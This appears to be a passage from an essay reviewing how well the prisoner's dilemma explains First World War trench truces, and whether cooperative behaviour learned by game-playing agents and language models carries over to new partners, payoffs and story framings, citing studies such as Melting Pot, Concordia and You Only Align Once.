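The partner was hard to identify because "the other side" was not one player. Gunners and frontline infantry had different incentives, and individual hotheads broke truces that their comrades wanted to keep. When enemy gunners opened fire, infantrymen could rarely strike back at them, so they persuaded their own gunners to shell the enemy infantry, who would then press the enemy gunners to stop. This worked better than retaliating against whoever fired, as Tit for Tat would have done. Units also rotated, so experienced soldiers taught newcomers the local rules, and the memory of earlier moves passed from person to person.

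Finally, the soldiers needed a shared idea of what counted as a defection. Accurate fire on an empty barn was hostile, but it helped keep the peace by showing what the guns could do without hurting anyone. Soldiers couldn't fake a raid on the enemy's trenches, because headquarters expected prisoners or casualties as proof, and each raid provoked another in return. Axelrod attributed the end of the truces to the policy of frequent raids.

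### How much the prisoner's dilemma explains

Northcott and Alexandrova conclude that the prisoner's dilemma doesn't explain the truces. Limited retaliation and harmless shows of force are consistent with it, but Northcott and Alexandrova point out that the facts of the war are also consistent with the law of gravity, which doesn't explain the truces either. Two players using Tit for Tat would never breach a truce, yet breaches were common. Ashworth estimated that truces existed only about a quarter of the time, and the model doesn't explain why the rest of the front had none, or how a truce began. Ashworth's history explains both, mainly by distinguishing elite units from the others.

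One of these failures is less serious than it looks, because models that allow for mistakes do predict breaches of the truces. Northcott and Alexandrova reply that nobody had applied these models to the trenches. Doing so might not have improved the fit much, since the strategies that do well in them retaliate less than one for one, and the soldiers retaliated three for one.

They count almost 16,000 articles on the prisoner's dilemma since 1960 but find very few that explain a particular event outside the laboratory. Similarly, in biology, they quote a 1995 review that found no evidence of cooperation between unrelated animals in any situation known to have prisoner's dilemma payoffs. A later review allowed one exception, a virus. They admit that one case study can't prove so general a claim, but they chose the trenches because this was the most famous detailed application and arguably the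 best.

The usual reply is that such models show how cooperation is possible, whether or not they describe any actual war. A simulation in which cooperation emerges among egoists is enough to refute the claim that it can't. Axelrod also defended simplicity as an aid to understanding, and called the repeated game "the E. coli of the social sciences", after the bacterium biologists study because it is easy to work with.

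Northcott and Alexandrova argue in reply that insight without explanation has no value of its own, except perhaps in suggesting where to look. The soldiers didn't need that suggestion, because they understood reciprocity, and many foresaw that raids would end the truces. One soldier wrote a story in which the Germans hand over a dead comrade so that the British can report a raid that never happened. The model also draws attention away from the rituals and moral feelings that kept truces going.

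This criticism doesn't refute the possibility claim, which was never about the trenches. But the possibility claim doesn't establish whether a given situation meets the model's conditions. As Northcott and Alexandrova point out, "cooperate" is good advice to two battalions only if they really are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The same problem arises when a program applies that advice in a new setting.

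### New partners

A learned behaviour can transfer in three ways. An agent might keep behaving well with unfamiliar partners, under different payoffs, or in situations not presented as games. A study can provide evidence of one kind of transfer but not the others.

Evolved strategies often fail even the mildest test, a change of partners. The exploitative strategies that Axelrod evolved in 1987 had adapted to eight fixed opponents, and Tit for Tat lost its lead when the field grew to 272 strategies.

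One response is to evolve motives instead of moves. In *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018), Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind worked with agents that learn by trial and error in grid worlds. In one, players harvest a shared resource that grows back only if they leave enough of it. On top of its points, each agent received an extra reward, shaped by evolution, that served as its motive. Theory predicts that this will not produce altruism if agents meet at random. Pairing cooperators with one another would help, but it requires reliable signs of who is cooperative, which such games normally lack. The researchers therefore selected motives by how well groups did and learned behaviour by how well individuals did. An agent with a motive can learn new moves to satisfy it, which a strategy encoded as a string of 70 letters cannot do. But cooperation in the games where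 the motives evolved doesn't show that they work elsewhere.

DeepMind designed its Melting Pot tests to measure transfer to new partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) presents about 85 test scenarios. According to *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), the tests mix agents with strangers in a game the agents already know, without further training. The researchers found weaknesses in standard learning methods that training scores had hidden. Because only the partners are unfamiliar, a good result would not show that the agents could play an unfamiliar game well.

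Training against many kinds of partner seems to help. Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents against a diverse mix of partners. The agents learned to identify their partner during an episode and adapt to it. Adapting made them vulnerable to extortion, as Press and Dyson's result had suggested. Because every agent could now pressure every other, they learned to cooperate. The method produced cooperation among agents that were all training, but this doesn't show how they would treat people.

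A cooperative disposition can also carry over to settings where it harms the agent. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports that in earlier studies, moral training made language models more cooperative but also easier for selfish partners to exploit.

### New payoffs, labels and histories

Even a fixed motive can produce different behaviour when the payoffs change. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes a simple motive of this kind, in which an agent's reward mixes its own points with the group's average. Let g be the weight on the average and 1 − g the weight on its own points. Against a cooperator, at the standard payoffs, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth

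5(1 − g) + 2.5g = 5 − 2.5g.

Against a cooperator, cooperating is better when the weight g is above 0.8. If the temptation payoff rises from 5 to 5.5, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but defecting is worth 5.5 − 2.75g and the threshold rises to about 0.91. An agent that evolved a weight of 0.85 would cooperate with cooperators in the first game and exploit them in the second.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma2-2b, a small language model from Google, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using rewards based on moral theories. The utilitarian reward was the two players' combined points, and the deontological reward penalized defecting on a partner who had just cooperated. They then tested the trained models on four other games with different payoff tables, and some of the learned strategies carried over.

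The failures are more informative. The utilitarian model cooperated every time. In the prisoner's dilemma this is the correct utilitarian choice, because cooperating always raises the total, from 5 to 6 if the partner cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the partner defects. Training on that game therefore can't distinguish a model that maximizes the total from one that has learned to pick a certain move. In a game where the learned move gave both players 1 and the other move gave both 4, only a model that maximizes the total would switch. The model's behaviour also changed when Tennant and colleagues swapped the labels of the moves, so it had learned at least something about the labels.

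*MoralReason* (2025) objects more broadly that the training was long and the test games were so similar to the training game that the results can hardly prove generalisation.

The names of the moves can affect how a model plays even without special training. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers varied the wording of a prisoner's dilemma for four models. When the moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", the larger models cooperated at or near 100% of the time, whatever the story or the payoffs. When the moves were called "Circle" and "Square", all four models mixed them erratically. A model that keeps cooperating after the payoffs change may be ignoring the payoffs, so a good test needs some games in which cooperating is not the right behaviour.

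How much history an agent can see can matter too, even if the game stays the same. Axelrod's players always remembered three rounds, but a deployed agent may have a long history with someone. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports how often models cooperated in four dilemmas when they could see different numbers of past rounds.

| Past rounds visible | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-3-12B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% | 100% |
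| 10 | 59% | 100% |
| 40 | 31% | 100% |
| 80 | 25% | 100% |

These figures are averages of three runs in one of the dilemmas, with the models answering without written reasoning. The decline is not steady (GPT-OSS-20B was at 71% with 20 rounds), and the runs with 40 rounds differed widely. In another dilemma, Llama-4-Scout cooperated 99% of the time with three visible rounds and never with five. A short test of such a model is weak evidence of how it would act in a long relationship.

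### Situations that nobody presents as a game

A story can also change what a model does when the underlying payoffs stay the same, as *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) notes from earlier research. The 2024 Concordia contest presented its dilemmas as stories. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five settings: friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and reality show contestants playing small games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Twenty-five teams wrote code to steer the same language model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters. They practised on public scenarios, and the organisers then scored their agents on 14 hidden ones with different places, times,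 numbers of players and partners. In some, copies of the agent were the majority, and in others a single copy played with unfamiliar agents.

The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the worst possible result to the best. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline. Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Several teams said their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, which suggests overfitting. Newer models are more capable than Gemma 2, so the score is a poor guide to what agents can do now, but the gap between practice and test scores would be worth measuring again.

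Concordia is only a partial test of the third claim. The hidden scenarios were variations on the same five settings, nearly all designed to reward cooperation, and the teams knew this. An agent outside a contest must first find out whether it is in a social dilemma.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) tests models further from their training game. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, training one version on moves calculated for a purely selfish player and another on moves calculated for a morally motivated one. They then gave both versions a pricing task and dilemmas about self-driving cars, and found that the trained preferences could affect choices in both settings. The car dilemmas have no payoff table, but they are still posed as explicit choices.

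The most extensive recent test is *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). It uses a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five, in which teammates argue and then vote on a move. The researchers had a larger model, Kimi-K2, play 10,000 games and kept only the examples in which it chose to cooperate and defended this by appeal to everyone's welfare, discarding arguments for retaliation. They trained Qwen3-14B on these examples and put one trained agent on a team with four untrained ones. In stories not used in training, the team's rate of cooperation rose from 25% to 62%.

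Not all of that gain came from learning to cooperate. A single agent trained on general reasoning problems raised the rate to 41%, though adding more did not raise it further. When the cooperative agent could announce its vote but not give reasons, the rate was 38%. The effect also depended on the story. In a separate set of five runs, one trained agent raised cooperation from 38% to 80% in a story about sharing computer chips, but only from 32% to 36% in one about a trade war.

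Hsing and colleagues next moved the model, without further training, to Sugarscape, a simulated grid where 100 agents need both sugar and spice to survive and must trade to get them. They told every agent to act as an exploiter.

| | Untrained population | Trained population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encounters that ended in a completed trade | 21.6% | 91.5% |
| Deaths from old age, not starvation | 13% | 85% |
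| Average lifespan, in time steps | 44.3 | 72.4 |

This is a large change in a very different world, and it went against the agents' instructions. But the trained agents interacted only with each other, so the test doesn't show how they would fare among untrained exploiters. Sugarscape also contains a prisoner's dilemma, because each agent can break a trade after agreeing to it.

In another test, the researchers mixed trained agents with an altruistic profile into a neutral, untrained population. Trades between the two kinds succeeded 76% to 83% of the time. Trades among untrained agents succeeded about 35% of the time without altruists and 38% when altruists made up half the population. The untrained agents did well with cooperative partners but hardly changed how they treated one another, apart from an improvement late in the run when half the population was trained. In a public goods game,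 which has different payoffs and no vote, untrained agents' contributions rose from 58.5 to 73.4 as the number of trained agents increased from zero to four.

The method can spread defection as well as cooperation. When the researchers trained an agent to argue for defection and put it among untrained LLaMA agents, cooperation fell from 62% to 13%. They had removed retaliation from the cooperative version's training examples, which makes it close to an unconditional cooperator. They say it is unclear whether its arguments would hold up against agents that deceive strategically.

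None of these studies gave a game-trained model ordinary work, such as handling a customer's complaint or sharing out tasks in an office, and checked whether it treated people differently. Tennant and colleagues included a short test of prompts without a payoff table. Hsing and colleagues tested their model on school mathematics and programming problems, where it scored almost exactly as before. Those problems test whether training damaged the model's skills, but they don't involve anyone the model could cheat.
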